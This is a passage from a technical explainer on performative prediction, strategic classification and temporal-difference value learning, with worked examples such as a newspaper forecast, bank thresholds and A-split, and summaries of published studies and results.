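E[ℓ(z; θ) × (dμ/dθ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

This is a score-function estimate, but the random variation is in the data rather than the model's outputs because everyone faces the same model. The developer can learn how the data respond only by comparing deployments, and needs at least as many earlier deployments as the model has parameters. This is feasible for a credit score with ten inputs, but infeasible for a large neural network unless the reaction depends on only a few summary quantities.

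Step 3 can also go wrong. Suppose the newspaper prints 0.50 for 10,000 banks and then 0.55 for another 10,000. Runs rise from about 56% to 58%, which gives the correct slope of 0.4. But sampling noise gives this slope a standard error of about 0.14, and an overestimate of that size would send the forecast to 1. Larger changes in the forecast would reduce the noise but could average over a bend in the response map. The error bound proved by Izzo and colleagues includes both effects, one growing as the changes get smaller and the other as they get larger.

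All their experiments used synthetic data, with ten trials each. In the first practical experiment, a seller sets prices between 0 and 5 for five goods, and average demand for each good falls by 1.5 units for every unit increase in its price. The seller observes 500 customers per deployment. With demand held fixed, a higher price always brings more revenue, so the direct term keeps raising prices until average demand is zero. This stable point is at prices of about 4.3 to 4.5, where expected revenue is also zero. The full gradient accounts for the fall in demand and brings prices down to half that level, where expected revenue is about 36 per customer.

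The second experiment used a spam filter with a single input. Spammers, but not ordinary senders, changed their messages in response to the filter. Performative gradient descent ended with a loss about 9% lower than gradient descent on the direct term. Full refitting after each deployment oscillated between two filters that were both much worse.

The third was a linear regression with a strong reaction, and the loss fell by more than a factor of ten. Both models' slopes can be worked out from the published settings. The stable model predicts that the outcome rises by 8.0 per unit of the input, while the actual rise when that model is in use is 15.0. The optimal model predicts a fall of 0.84 per unit, and the outcome actually rises by 0.26 when it is in use. The optimal model's errors are far smaller, but it gets the direction of the relationship wrong. This is partly because the loss included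 a penalty on large parameters.

### Fitting the response map first

Performative gradient descent estimates a new local slope at every step. Miller and colleagues instead fit the whole response map first and then optimize on a computer, without further deployments. Their method assumes that the data shift in a straight line with the parameters:

z = z₀ + Mθ

where z₀ is what the data would be without any reaction and M is an unknown matrix. In the first stage, the developer deploys many randomly chosen models and estimates M by regressing the observed data on the parameters. The developer then repeatedly deploys a model with all parameters at zero to collect samples of z₀. In the second stage, the developer shifts each stored sample by the estimated Mθ and minimizes the average loss over θ.

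The second stage uses the pathwise estimator. Mathematicians call D(θ) the push-forward of the distribution of z₀, because each base sample is moved to a new position that depends on θ. The gradient follows the sample along:

∇J = E[∇_θ ℓ] + E[(∂z/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_z ℓ]

The first expectation is the direct term. The second is the response term, which combines how the loss changes as the data point moves with how the data point moves as the model changes. This form needs no formula for the probability of z, but the loss must be differentiable with respect to the data. Izzo and colleagues used the same rewriting for their regression, where they had too few observations at each input value to estimate the distribution directly.

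Training needs far less data when the form of the data's response to the model is known. To come within Δ of the lowest loss with d parameters, the two-stage method needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ, while general methods that only compare losses need roughly d²/Δ². In a version of the lending simulation, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while a derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. This test favoured the two-stage method because the simulated applicants shifted their data linearly, exactly as the method assumes.

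The first stage also has a drawback that the sample counts don't measure. A lender that deploys randomly chosen models gives and refuses real loans more or less at random. It could test only small variations on its current model, but would then learn little about very different models.

### When the fitted map is wrong

Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, put a limit on the harm that a fitted map's statistical and misspecification errors can do. They prove that the loss in use exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

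2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between the true loss and the loss predicted by the best-fitting map in the family. Collecting more data reduces only the statistical error, not the misspecification error.

Their coin example shows how this can mislead a careful developer. The forecast is θ, and the coin comes up heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The developer fits a straight line, 0.5 + βθ, to an unlimited number of trials with forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With μ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the best fit is β = 0.25, and optimizing through it gives a forecast of 0.75. When the developer deploys this forecast, heads come up 68.75% of the time, exactly as the fitted line predicts. But the true slope at that point is 0.40, while the fitted slope is 0.25. Under the true map, the loss would keep falling, from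 0.219 to 0.200, as the forecast rose from 0.75 to 1. Testing predictions at the deployed model can't detect this kind of error, because it checks only the map's value there, and the response term depends on the slope.

Lin and Zrnic still argue for using imperfect maps, and the error rates support this when data are scarce. They compare their method with an earlier bandit algorithm that makes no assumption about the form of the map. With ten parameters, halving that algorithm's guaranteed error takes about 2,000 times as much data, whereas halving the statistical error of a fitted map takes about four times as much. In their simulations, the plug-in method improved quickly and then stopped at an excess loss due to the misspecification, while performative gradient descent and the derivative-free method improved slowly. They also warn that a coarse map may represent some demographic groups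 badly, and an average loss can hide this.

Distributionally robust methods choose the model with the lowest worst-case loss over all maps within a set distance of the fitted one. If the true map lies within that distance, the model's loss in deployment cannot exceed the computed worst case.

Suppose the newspaper knows that printing 0.60 leads to a probability of 0.60, but knows only that the slope is between 0.3 and 0.5. If it assumes a slope of 0.5, it prints 1 and expects a loss of 0.200, but the actual loss is 0.240. The robust choice is to print 0.675, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.238 and gives an actual loss of 0.235. If the slope might be as low as zero, the robust choice is the honest forecast of 0.60. Exaggeration reduces the loss only if readers react, so doubt about the reaction makes it less attractive. This result is specific to the example, and a robust method can still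 steer the outcome when the direction of the reaction is certain.

### Whether the lowest loss is the right goal

Most later papers look for stable points. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), finding optimal points requires much stricter conditions. Izzo and colleagues regard stability as a distraction from what they call the primary objective of training, a low loss for the model in use. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement. The pricing experiment supports their view best, because the response term gives the seller accurate information about customers, and following it raises the seller's revenue and lowers customers' prices.

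Other examples in the same papers suggest the opposite. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, the model predicts an outcome of θx for a person with feature x, and the actual outcome then has a mean of θx and a spread that grows with θ. Every θ is stable, but the optimal one is θ = 0, which predicts zero for everybody and makes that prediction come true. Miller and colleagues use this example to show that stability guarantees nothing about the loss. They also mention students who stop studying after a bad prediction. If the outcome in their example is an exam mark, the "optimal" model makes every student score zero, because no result is easier to predict. The coin example in Perdomo and colleagues' original paper has a milder form of the problem, because its optimal forecast is more extreme than its stable one, as in the newspaper example.

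The loss doesn't distinguish between a seller who has understood customers and a forecaster who has made people more predictable. Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for bad outcomes. Such a penalty depends only on the data, so its gradient has no direct term. Retraining therefore ignores it, and only a method that uses the response term can act on it. The newspaper could add 0.2 to its loss for every bank run, which would lower its best-scoring forecast from 0.80 to 0.60, where the forecast matches the real probability. With a penalty of 0.4, however, it would understate the risk to calm savers, printing 0.40 when the real probability was 0.52. Somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, which changes what the model steers towards.

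How much this matters depends on how far a developer can move people. In 2022, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure called performative power, which is the largest average change in people's data that a firm can cause by choosing a different algorithm. The newspaper, for example, can raise the number of runs per hundred banks from 36, if it prints nothing, to 76. Low power also limits the benefit of steering. If a firm can shift the data by an average distance of at most P, the shift can change any model's loss by at most L × P. Anticipating the reaction can therefore beat an ordinary fit to the undisturbed data by at most 2 × L × P. A small lender among many has little to gain from the response term, while a dominant platform may have a lot to gain. Performative power measures only the size of the change, and a large change may be good.

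So far, people have reacted to the same model that the loss scores. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) drops this assumption and studies institutions that disclose one model while deploying another. In the newspaper example, if the newspaper prints 1 but is scored on a private forecast of 0.76, its loss is 0.182, well below the 0.232 of the performative optimum, and 76 of every 100 banks fail. When the printed forecast was also the scored one, the direct term limited exaggeration. A forecast that is only published has no direct term, so its gradient is just the response term and nothing in the loss keeps it close to the truth.

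*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for an equilibrium of either kind. It argues that predictions always change what they predict, so institutions should keep examining and adjusting how they use them. This is sound advice for a hospital or an employment office, but it doesn't settle which gradient to use in the meantime.

### Evidence from real deployments

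Almost none of this has been tried on people. Kehrenberg and colleagues find real-world experiments in only a small part of the literature. Most studies use semi-synthetic data, which combine real records with a simulated reaction, as the lending simulation does. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of work from 2019 to 2025, finds that researchers demonstrated many proposed methods on theoretical models or synthetic data, and calls for studies in real settings. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses real records from Germany's public employment service to illustrate its bounds on how well a model generalizes when its predictions change the data.

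The simulations are good evidence that these algorithms can find the optimum of a response map written by a researcher. They are much weaker evidence that a developer could estimate the slope of a real population's reaction, and the algorithms depend on that estimate. Real people may also react slowly. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), Izzo, Ying and Zou extended their algorithm to populations that adapt over several deployments, again with convergence guarantees. If people need a year to adjust, a developer who measures the slope after a week will underestimate it.

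## Classifiers trained through applicants' responses

A developer can derive a response map from an assumption about what people want, instead of estimating it from past deployments. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) did this for decisions such as loans and school admissions. In its opening example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If a school selects pupils by this number, parents can buy books that nobody reads. The classifier then changes its own input, the child's features, but not the label, which is whether the child will do well.

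### A threshold within reach

Hardt and colleagues describe a game with two moves. The institution publishes a classifier f, which returns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant with features x then picks the new features x′ that maximize the decision minus the cost of the change:

Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of f(x′) − c(x, x′)

An applicant gains 2 when the decision changes from −1 to +1. A rejected applicant therefore looks for the features that f accepts with the lowest cost of change, and adopts them if that cost is less than 2. All other applicants keep their original features. The institution wants its decision on the changed features to match the original label.

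Suppose a bank uses a single score, spread evenly from 0 to 2 among its applicants, and those who start with at least 1 will repay. Raising the score costs 4 per unit and a loan is worth 2 to each applicant, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 0.5. If the bank sets its threshold at 1, everyone who starts between 0.5 and 1 moves up to 1, and a quarter of all applicants get loans that they won't repay. If it sets the threshold at 1.5, only applicants who start with at least 1 get loans, and the bank makes no mistakes. But half of the qualified applicants must now raise their scores, at a cost of up to 2 each, when they would have passed the old threshold without doing so.

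Retraining on the changed scores stops at a threshold of 1.25, short of the optimum. For instance, when the threshold is 1.1, the bank sees a crowd of applicants at exactly 1.1, four-fifths of them unqualified. It moves the threshold just above them, and the applicants raise their scores to meet it. At 1.25, half of the crowd is qualified, so rejecting it no longer helps. Every threshold from 1.25 to 1.5 is performatively stable, and 1.5 is performatively optimal.

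| Threshold | Loans to unqualified applicants, as a share of all applicants | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, ignoring responses | 25% | 0 |
| 1.25, where retraining stops | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| 1.50, anticipating responses | 0% | 0.50 |

Hardt and colleagues find the higher threshold with an algorithm that uses no gradient. It ranks the labelled examples by what their features cost to acquire, then tests candidate thresholds, assuming that anyone within a cost of 2 of the threshold will cross it. This works when the cost of a change depends only on one price for the old features and another for the new ones. They prove that for arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

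### Differentiating through a choice

In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) wanted a method that would handle more kinds of cost and fit into ordinary gradient training. Gradient training doesn't work with applicants' exact best responses. In the bank example, an applicant who moves lands on the threshold. If the threshold rises slightly, the applicant moves with it and passes by the same margin, so the direct and response terms of the gradient cancel. The bank benefits from a higher threshold only because people at the edge of the reachable range give up. Each of them gives up abruptly, so backpropagation misses this benefit, just as it misses the jump in a simulated bank run.

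Levanon and Rosenfeld get around this in four steps:

1. They replace the yes-or-no decision in the applicant's problem with a smooth curve. If z is the classifier's raw score, the curve is σ(z) = ½√((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/τ − 1)² + 1). It climbs gradually from −1 to +1, and a smaller τ makes it more like a step.
2. They solve the applicant's problem numerically. One part of σ curves upwards, which could create several peaks. The program replaces this part with a straight line at its current guess, finds the single peak of what remains, and repeats from there. Most runs needed no more than five rounds.
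3. They differentiate the solution. At the peak, one more small change to the features would gain as much as it costs. This balance must still hold after a slight change in the classifier's weights, which determines how far the peak moves. An existing solver for such problems returns the derivative.
4. They compute the classification loss on the changed features, backpropagate through both the classifier and the solved response, and update the weights. Every update starts from freshly computed responses.

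A network component that solves a problem in this way is called an optimization layer. Its derivative supplies the response term.

The main test used data on 7,076 users of a social network, half of them spammers. A classifier trained without regard to responses was right 81% of the time on unchanged features. Its accuracy fell to about 54% once simulated users responded, compared with 50% for guessing. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, which assumed a simpler cost formula than the one the users followed, reached about 69% when the two formulas nearly agreed and dropped to 50% as they diverged. Training through the response restored accuracy to about 80% over most of the range of costs. Levanon and Rosenfeld also tested this method on records of credit-card defaults, card fraud and firms in financial distress, where its accuracy again came close to that on unchanged data.

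The simulated users followed the same formula in training and testing, except that their decision curve was sharper in testing. Two experiments on synthetic data tested the effect of training with a wrong formula. In one, the developer assumed that changes cost four times as much as they did, and accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 74%. Training for the worst case over a range of possible costs raised it to 91%. In the other, the data points could move only along a curve, but training assumed that they could move freely. Accuracy was 52%, compared with 89% for a classifier that ignored responses.

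### Simulated applicants for neural networks

Levanon and Rosenfeld's method needs a raw score that is linear in whatever people can change. Their network for financial distress met this condition because a firm could change only its latest figures, not its history, and those figures entered the score linearly. With a general neural network, the boundary between acceptance and rejection can bend in many places, and a search for the easiest way across may end at a harder one. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) concludes that plugging a model of human responses into existing learning methods doesn't always work.

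A common shortcut has the simulated applicant maximize the raw score minus the cost, ignoring the yes-or-no decision. According to Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, this is in effect how Perdomo and colleagues simulated their borrowers. The shortcut changes which applicants move. If a rise of d in the bank's single score now costs 8d², a rise of 0.5 still costs 2. When the raw score is θ(x − t), with t the threshold, the shortcut raises every applicant by θ/16, however near or far the threshold is. Classifiers with θ = 1 and θ = 16 make identical decisions, but the simulated responses to them differ. With θ = 1, everyone rises by 0.0625, and the simulation misses seven-eighths of the people who would really cross the threshold. With θ = 16, everyone rises by 1 at a cost of 8, four times what acceptance is worth.

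Geary and colleagues instead search for the lowest-cost change to an applicant's features that gets the applicant accepted and has a cost below 2. Their method gives each of these two conditions a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty for violating it. The method alternates between changing the features to reduce the cost plus the penalties, and raising the penalty on any condition that the features still violate. It reproduced the exact best response on a linear classifier, but on a neural network it can still stop at a change that has the lowest cost only among similar changes.

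*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) compares the Lagrangian method with the shortcut on nine datasets. The comparison cancelled any simulated move that cost too much or failed to win acceptance, so every applicant who still crossed would also cross under the exact best response. The method that finds more crossings is therefore more accurate. Against linear classifiers, the Lagrangian method found more on all nine datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of loan records, it found that 24.9% of applicants could cross, while the shortcut found 3.8%. Against neural networks, it found more on eight datasets, with 20.9% against 5.0% on the loan records. It may still miss many people, because the researchers had set the costs so that about half of the points could game a linear classifier, but the method found at most 38% on any dataset.

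Training a classifier against weak simulated responses does little to prepare it for stronger ones. In the 2025 experiments on the same loan records, a neural network trained without responses was right on 73.6% of unchanged applications and on 50.0% after the Lagrangian response. Training against the shortcut left accuracy after the Lagrangian response at 50.1%. Training against the Lagrangian response itself raised that accuracy to 54.3% but lowered accuracy on unchanged applications to 62.5%.

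All of that training used only the direct term, because the program computed the changed features and then held them fixed. In 2026, Geary and colleagues added the response term, using the same kind of balance condition as in step 3 above. Their comparison comes close to directly testing what happens when a developer cuts this gradient. The table gives the neural networks' percentage accuracy after applicants respond.

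| Dataset | Trained without responses | Lagrangian response, direct term only | Lagrangian response, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Credit-card default | 81.6 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Employee | 74.9 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Houses | 93.3 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| HR analytics | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mobile | 62.2 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
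| Statlog | 71.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Water quality | 60.1 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

The full gradient beat the direct term alone on seven of the nine datasets, and Geary and colleagues describe it as consistently better. But the gain clearly exceeded the margin of error on only three datasets (bank churn, loan records and houses), and those margins reflect only the size of the test sets, not the variation between training runs. On the mobile data, the full gradient scored more than 21 points lower, enough to make its average over all nine datasets slightly lower.

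It is also unclear why the full gradient helped where it did. An applicant who moves just far enough to pass will still just pass after a small shift in the boundary. The exact direct and response terms therefore cancel, as they do in the bank example, and these applicants contribute nothing to the exact full gradient. Geary and colleagues cut the applicant's search short and approximate the derivative, so their two terms need not cancel completely. Their experiments don't separate the effect of the exact response term from that of these approximations.

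### Who pays for the accuracy

In the bank example, the higher threshold protects the bank from unqualified borrowers at the expense of qualified ones. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove that this trade-off is general. They define the social burden as the average, over qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could win acceptance:

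burden(f) = E[min c(x, x′) over all x′ that f accepts | qualified]

Milli and colleagues assume that people spend more the further they raise their apparent chance of being qualified, and spend nothing to lower it. Under this assumption, any classifier that is more accurate than the ordinary one after people respond also has a higher social burden. The institution can choose any threshold from the ordinary one to the most accurate one, and the burden is highest at the most accurate. They criticize earlier work for considering only the two ends of this range. In the bank example, raising the threshold from 1.25 to 1.5 removes the last 12.5 points of error and quadruples the burden.

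The burden also falls unevenly. If some applicants face a cost of 8 per unit instead of 4, they will raise their scores by at most 0.25. With the threshold at 1.5, those who score between 1 and 1.25 give up, and the bank turns them away although they would have repaid. Milli and colleagues prove that raising the threshold widens the gap in burden between groups when one group faces higher costs or when its qualified members start with lower scores. In 301,536 US credit scores, they found the second condition: Black borrowers who repaid had lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When they simulated a cost per point, every rise in the threshold widened the gap.

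A developer can include the applicants' interests in the loss. Levanon and Rosenfeld tried three penalties: one for low applicant welfare (the decision minus the cost), one for social burden, and one for lack of recourse, meaning that a rejected applicant cannot reverse the decision at a reasonable cost. On the credit-card data, giving any of these penalties a small weight greatly improved the measure it targeted, with little or no loss of accuracy.

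This doesn't contradict Milli and colleagues' theorem, because several classifiers can be equally accurate and impose different burdens. Suppose none of the bank's applicants scores between 1 and 1.4. Every threshold from 1.5 to just under 1.9 then classifies them all correctly, but the burden on an applicant who scores 1.4 is 0.4 at the lowest of these thresholds and almost 2 at the highest. A loss that counts only errors is the same at all of them, so training on it doesn't favor the lowest.

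The changes so far have been cosmetic, but applicants can also improve in substance, as a student does by studying for an exam. If the bank's applicants raise their scores by becoming better able to repay, the original threshold of 1 is the right one. Everyone between 0.5 and 1 improves, and the bank can safely lend to them. A threshold of 1.5 would remove their reason to improve and make applicants who already qualify raise their scores needlessly. Training with fixed labels would still raise the threshold, because it would count lending to each improved borrower as an error. To reward improvement, the developer has to let the label change along with the features.

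*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can cheat, improve or do nothing. Improving is harder than cheating but tends to raise the score further. A firm that anticipates these responses and considers only its own benefit sets a stricter threshold than one that doesn't anticipate them. More people then improve, because cheating is less likely to get them over the threshold. The paper also finds that a firm that equalizes acceptance between groups without anticipating responses can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. These results come from proofs and from simulations based on credit-score statistics. Whether a higher threshold encourages learning or only makes acceptance harder depends on how hard it is to improve and what improvement achieves, and the developer has to know both before writing the response into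 the program.

### How real people respond

The best field evidence comes from Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They built a smartphone app that imitated the digital lenders common in Kenya, which predict repayment from how people use their phones, and recruited 1,557 people. They first measured how hard it was to game such predictions by paying randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, for example by making more calls in a week. Participants found outgoing communication easier to change than incoming, text messages easier than calls, and simple measures such as the average length of a call easier than complex ones such as its variability.

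They then fitted prediction rules that anticipate the changes. In their model, the rule is linear with weights β, changing behaviour has a quadratic cost with matrix C, and people always prefer a higher predicted value. A person's best response is then to shift their behaviour by C⁻¹β. This shift has the same form as the shortcut that fails for yes-or-no decisions, but it is correct here because the reward rises steadily with the score. The fitted weights minimize the error after this shift, so the rule relies less on habits that people can easily change.

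To test the rules, Björkegren and colleagues offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When participants learned how the rule worked, the predictive performance of standard rules fell by 23% on average, while that of rules that anticipated gaming fell by about 8%. This is good evidence that a response model can help with real people when somebody has measured how hard it is for them to change the behavior the rule uses.

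People also misjudge the classifier. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, gave participants information about the weight of each feature and a budget for changing them. Participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one. These errors were larger when there were many features or the weights were very unequal. Some participants put extra effort into whichever feature started lowest. Such errors lead some applicants to fall short, others to do more than they need to, and others not to try. The paper proves that they can also leave the institution worse off, for example when qualified people fall short while unqualified people overshoot and get in.

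Milli and colleagues also doubt that people respond exactly as the formula assumes, and the bank example shows how a mistaken assumption can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose the bank trains for climbs of 0.5 and sets its threshold at 1.5, but its applicants climb by at most 0.2. The bank turns away everyone whose original score is between 1 and 1.3, and makes the wrong decision for 15% of all applicants. If it had ignored gaming and kept the threshold at 1, it would have been wrong about only 10%. They suggest starting at the ordinary threshold and raising it gradually as applicants learn how the classifier works. They give the example of self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to teach one another how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

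## Value learning with a fixed or a moving target

In the cases so far, the training target moved because savers, spammers or applicants reacted to the model. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, the target often moves because it contains one of the model's own predictions. The developer again has to decide whether the gradient should pass through the target. Developers usually block that gradient, which makes the predictions more accurate in some problems but causes them to grow without limit in others.

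### Learning from the next prediction

A value function V(s) predicts the total reward that an agent will collect from state s onwards if it keeps to its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the agent receives a reward r and moves to state s′, the true values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

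A developer could let the agent finish many attempts, record the total reward that followed each state, and train V on these totals as fixed labels. Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the end. After each step it compares V(s) with the target r + γV(s′), which combines one real reward with the model's next prediction. The gap is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Sutton (1988) traces temporal-difference (TD) methods back to Samuel's checkers program, which compared its evaluations of two successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier evaluation. He argues that TD methods converge faster and predict better than conventional methods.

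V(s) and V(s′) depend on the same parameters θ, so training can shrink the TD error by changing either of them. With a step size α, the two updates are

semi-gradient: θ ← θ + α δ ∇V(s)

residual gradient: θ ← θ + α δ [∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)]

The semi-gradient update puts a stop-gradient on the target. Like Samuel's program, it moves the earlier prediction towards the later one. The residual-gradient update, from Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995), also differentiates the target, so it moves the two predictions towards each other. The added term, −γ∇V(s′), corresponds to the response term in the earlier cases.

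### The A-split example

A textbook example called A-split shows what the added piece can do. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The model stores a separate number for each state, so it can represent the true values exactly: ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

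Semi-gradient learning converges to these values. The targets for B and C are the actual final rewards, and A's value converges to the average of B's and C's values. The residual gradient also gives ½ for A, but it gives ¾ for B and ¼ for C.

To see why, suppose the predictions start at the true values. When an episode goes from A to B, the prediction jumps from ½ to 1. The residual gradient shrinks this jump by raising A's value and lowering B's. An episode through C lowers A's value and raises C's. Over many episodes the changes to A cancel, but B's value keeps falling and C's keeps rising until the updates toward the final rewards balance these changes. For B this happens at ¾, which is ¼ above A's value and ¼ below B's final reward.

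| Values of A, B and C | Squared TD error, first step | Squared TD error, second step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½, 1, 0 (true) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| ½, ¾, ¼ (residual gradient) | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The wrong values have half the loss of the true ones. Like the newspaper's Brier loss, the average squared TD error is the sum of an inaccuracy and an uncertainty:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

At A, the average error E[δ] is zero for both sets of values, but the variance of the error falls from 1/4 to 1/16 when the predictions for B and C move closer together. The residual gradient lowers the loss by making the model's own later predictions easier to predict, whereas the newspaper's model lowered its loss by making bank runs easier to predict. B still gives a reward of 1 every time, so a developer who used the residual gradient's values to choose between B and a sure reward of 0.8 would take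 the 0.8 and get 0.2 less.

### Two draws of the next state

The obvious repair is to leave out the variance and minimize only the squared Bellman error, (E[δ])². In A-split, it is zero everywhere at the true values and nowhere else. Its gradient is

2 × E[δ] × E[∇δ]

which multiplies two averages over the next state. The residual-gradient update above uses a single observed next state for both. It therefore estimates E[δ∇δ], which contains the gradient of the variance as well, and the textbook name for it is the naive residual gradient. An unbiased estimate needs two independent draws of the next state, one to measure the TD error and another to decide which later prediction to adjust. This is the double-sampling problem.

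With two draws, the true values in A-split stay the same on average. If the first draw is B, the error is +½, and the update lowers either B's value or C's, with equal probability. If the first draw is C, the error is −½, and the update raises either B's value or C's, also with equal probability. These changes cancel over many episodes.

A simulator can supply the second draw by returning to the earlier state and running the step again, but a robot that has slipped on a wet floor can't return to the moment before it slipped. If the environment is deterministic, one draw is enough because the second would be identical.

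Even two draws don't help if the example changes slightly. Suppose that A is really two states, one that always leads to B and one that always leads to C, but the model can't tell them apart and has to give them the same value. Each step is now deterministic, so the second draw repeats the first, and the residual gradient ends at ¾ and ¼ again. In this version, those values do minimize the squared Bellman error.

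In both versions, the agent records A, then B or C equally often, then a reward of 1 after B or 0 after C. But the squared Bellman error is lowest when B and C are valued at 1 and 0 in one version and at ¾ and ¼ in the other, so a learner cannot find the minimum from recorded data alone, however much it has. Semi-gradient learning arrives at 1 and 0 in both versions.

### When a frozen target runs away

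Semi-gradient learning can fail much worse than this. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and values two states at w and 2w. No state gives any reward, so the correct w is 0. The model trains repeatedly on a step from the first state to the second.

With γ = 0.9 and w = 10, the target is 18 and the TD error is 8. A semi-gradient update with a step size of 0.1 raises w to 10.8. This also raises the target to 19.44, so the error grows to 8.64. Each update multiplies w by 1.08.

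The derivative of the loss ½δ² is −8 with the target held fixed, and the part that passes through the target adds 14.4. The total is +6.4, so the residual gradient lowers w to 9.36 and eventually to 0. The semi-gradient fails here, as retraining diverged in Miller and colleagues' example, because the omitted part of the gradient is larger than the rest and has the opposite sign.

The example leaves out what happens after the second state. If the agent also trained on the steps that follow, as often as its policy takes them, those updates would bring 2w back down. Under this condition, semi-gradient learning provably converges for models that are linear in their parameters. This guarantee doesn't hold for off-policy training, where the data come from a different policy, for instance because the agent explores or learns from old recordings.

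This happens in Baird's counterexample. A common version has seven states and no rewards, so every true value is 0, and the model can represent that exactly by setting its eight parameters to 0. The model's estimate is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states, where each state has its own wᵢ, and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. The policy under evaluation always goes to the seventh state, but the data contain all seven equally often.

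At the usual starting point, the seventh state has a value of 12 and the others have a value of 3. With γ = 0.99, the TD error is +8.88 at each of the six states and −0.12 at the seventh. All seven updates change w₈, so the six large increases outweigh the small decrease. Increasing w₈ raises the seventh state's value, which sets the target for the other six, twice as fast as it raises their own values. The parameters diverge for any positive step size, even if the developer eliminates sampling noise by computing every average exactly.

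This kind of divergence requires a combination of parameters shared across states, targets that contain the model's own predictions, and off-policy data. A developer can avoid it by removing any one of the three, but all three are useful. Shared parameters let a model handle more states than it could list, targets that contain predictions often greatly speed up learning, and off-policy data let an agent learn from experience that its current policy didn't produce.

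*Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the resulting dilemma. Residual-gradient methods follow the gradient of an actual loss function, so under mild conditions they converge to a local minimum, even with neural networks and off-policy data. Most semi-gradient methods can diverge in those settings, but some of the field's best-known successes use them, such as DQN (deep Q-network), which reached human-level play on Atari games.

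Baird also proposed mixing the two updates, with a weight φ on the derivative through the target, so that φ = 0 gives the semi-gradient and φ = 1 gives the residual gradient. In the example with w and 2w, the parameter stops growing once φ exceeds about 0.56. At φ = 0.6, which is stable in that example, A-split still settles on 0.81 for B and 0.19 for C, so the mixture keeps most of the distortion.

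### Target networks and gradient-TD methods

DQN keeps the stop-gradient and also updates the target less often. It computes its targets with a target network, an older copy of the model that it replaces only at intervals, so the targets stay fixed between replacements.

Each refresh of the copy works like a round of retraining in performative prediction, so whether the process settles depends on how far the targets move when the model changes. In the example with w and 2w, fitting the frozen target completely before each refresh multiplies w by 1.8 each time.

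A fuller version of the example includes the steps that follow. From the second state, the agent stays there with a probability of 95% and otherwise the episode ends. If the model fits both states as closely as it can, each refresh multiplies w by

γ × (6 − 4 × 0.05) / 5

which is about 1.15 for γ = 0.99. A target network therefore makes the target less jumpy without guaranteeing that the values converge.

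Gradient-TD methods keep the derivative through the target but change what multiplies it. They train a second set of parameters, v, to predict the average TD error in each state. For a linear model with V(s) = wᵀx, where x lists the features of state s and x′ those of the next state, one version is

w ← w + α[δx − γx′(vᵀx)]

v ← v + β(δ − vᵀx)x

The δx term is the ordinary semi-gradient update. In the correction, the estimated average error vᵀx replaces the single error just observed, so the method doesn't need a second draw of the next state. The method therefore passes a gradient through the target only to the extent that the error is systematic. At the true values in A-split, the average error at A is zero, so the correction vanishes and B and C keep their values. In the example with w and 2w, the error is the same on every step, so vᵀx comes to match it, the correction applies in full,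 and w shrinks.

This update's loss is the projected Bellman error, which measures only the part of the Bellman error that the model could correct with its features. Unlike the squared Bellman error, it can be calculated from recorded data.

| Method | B and C in A-split | B and C when A hides two states | w in the example with w and 2w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-gradient | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | grows without limit |
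| Semi-gradient with a target network | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | grows without limit |
| Residual gradient, one draw | ¾ and ¼ | ¾ and ¼ | shrinks to 0 |
| Residual gradient, two draws | 1 and 0 | ¾ and ¼ | shrinks to 0 |
| Gradient-TD | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | shrinks to 0 |

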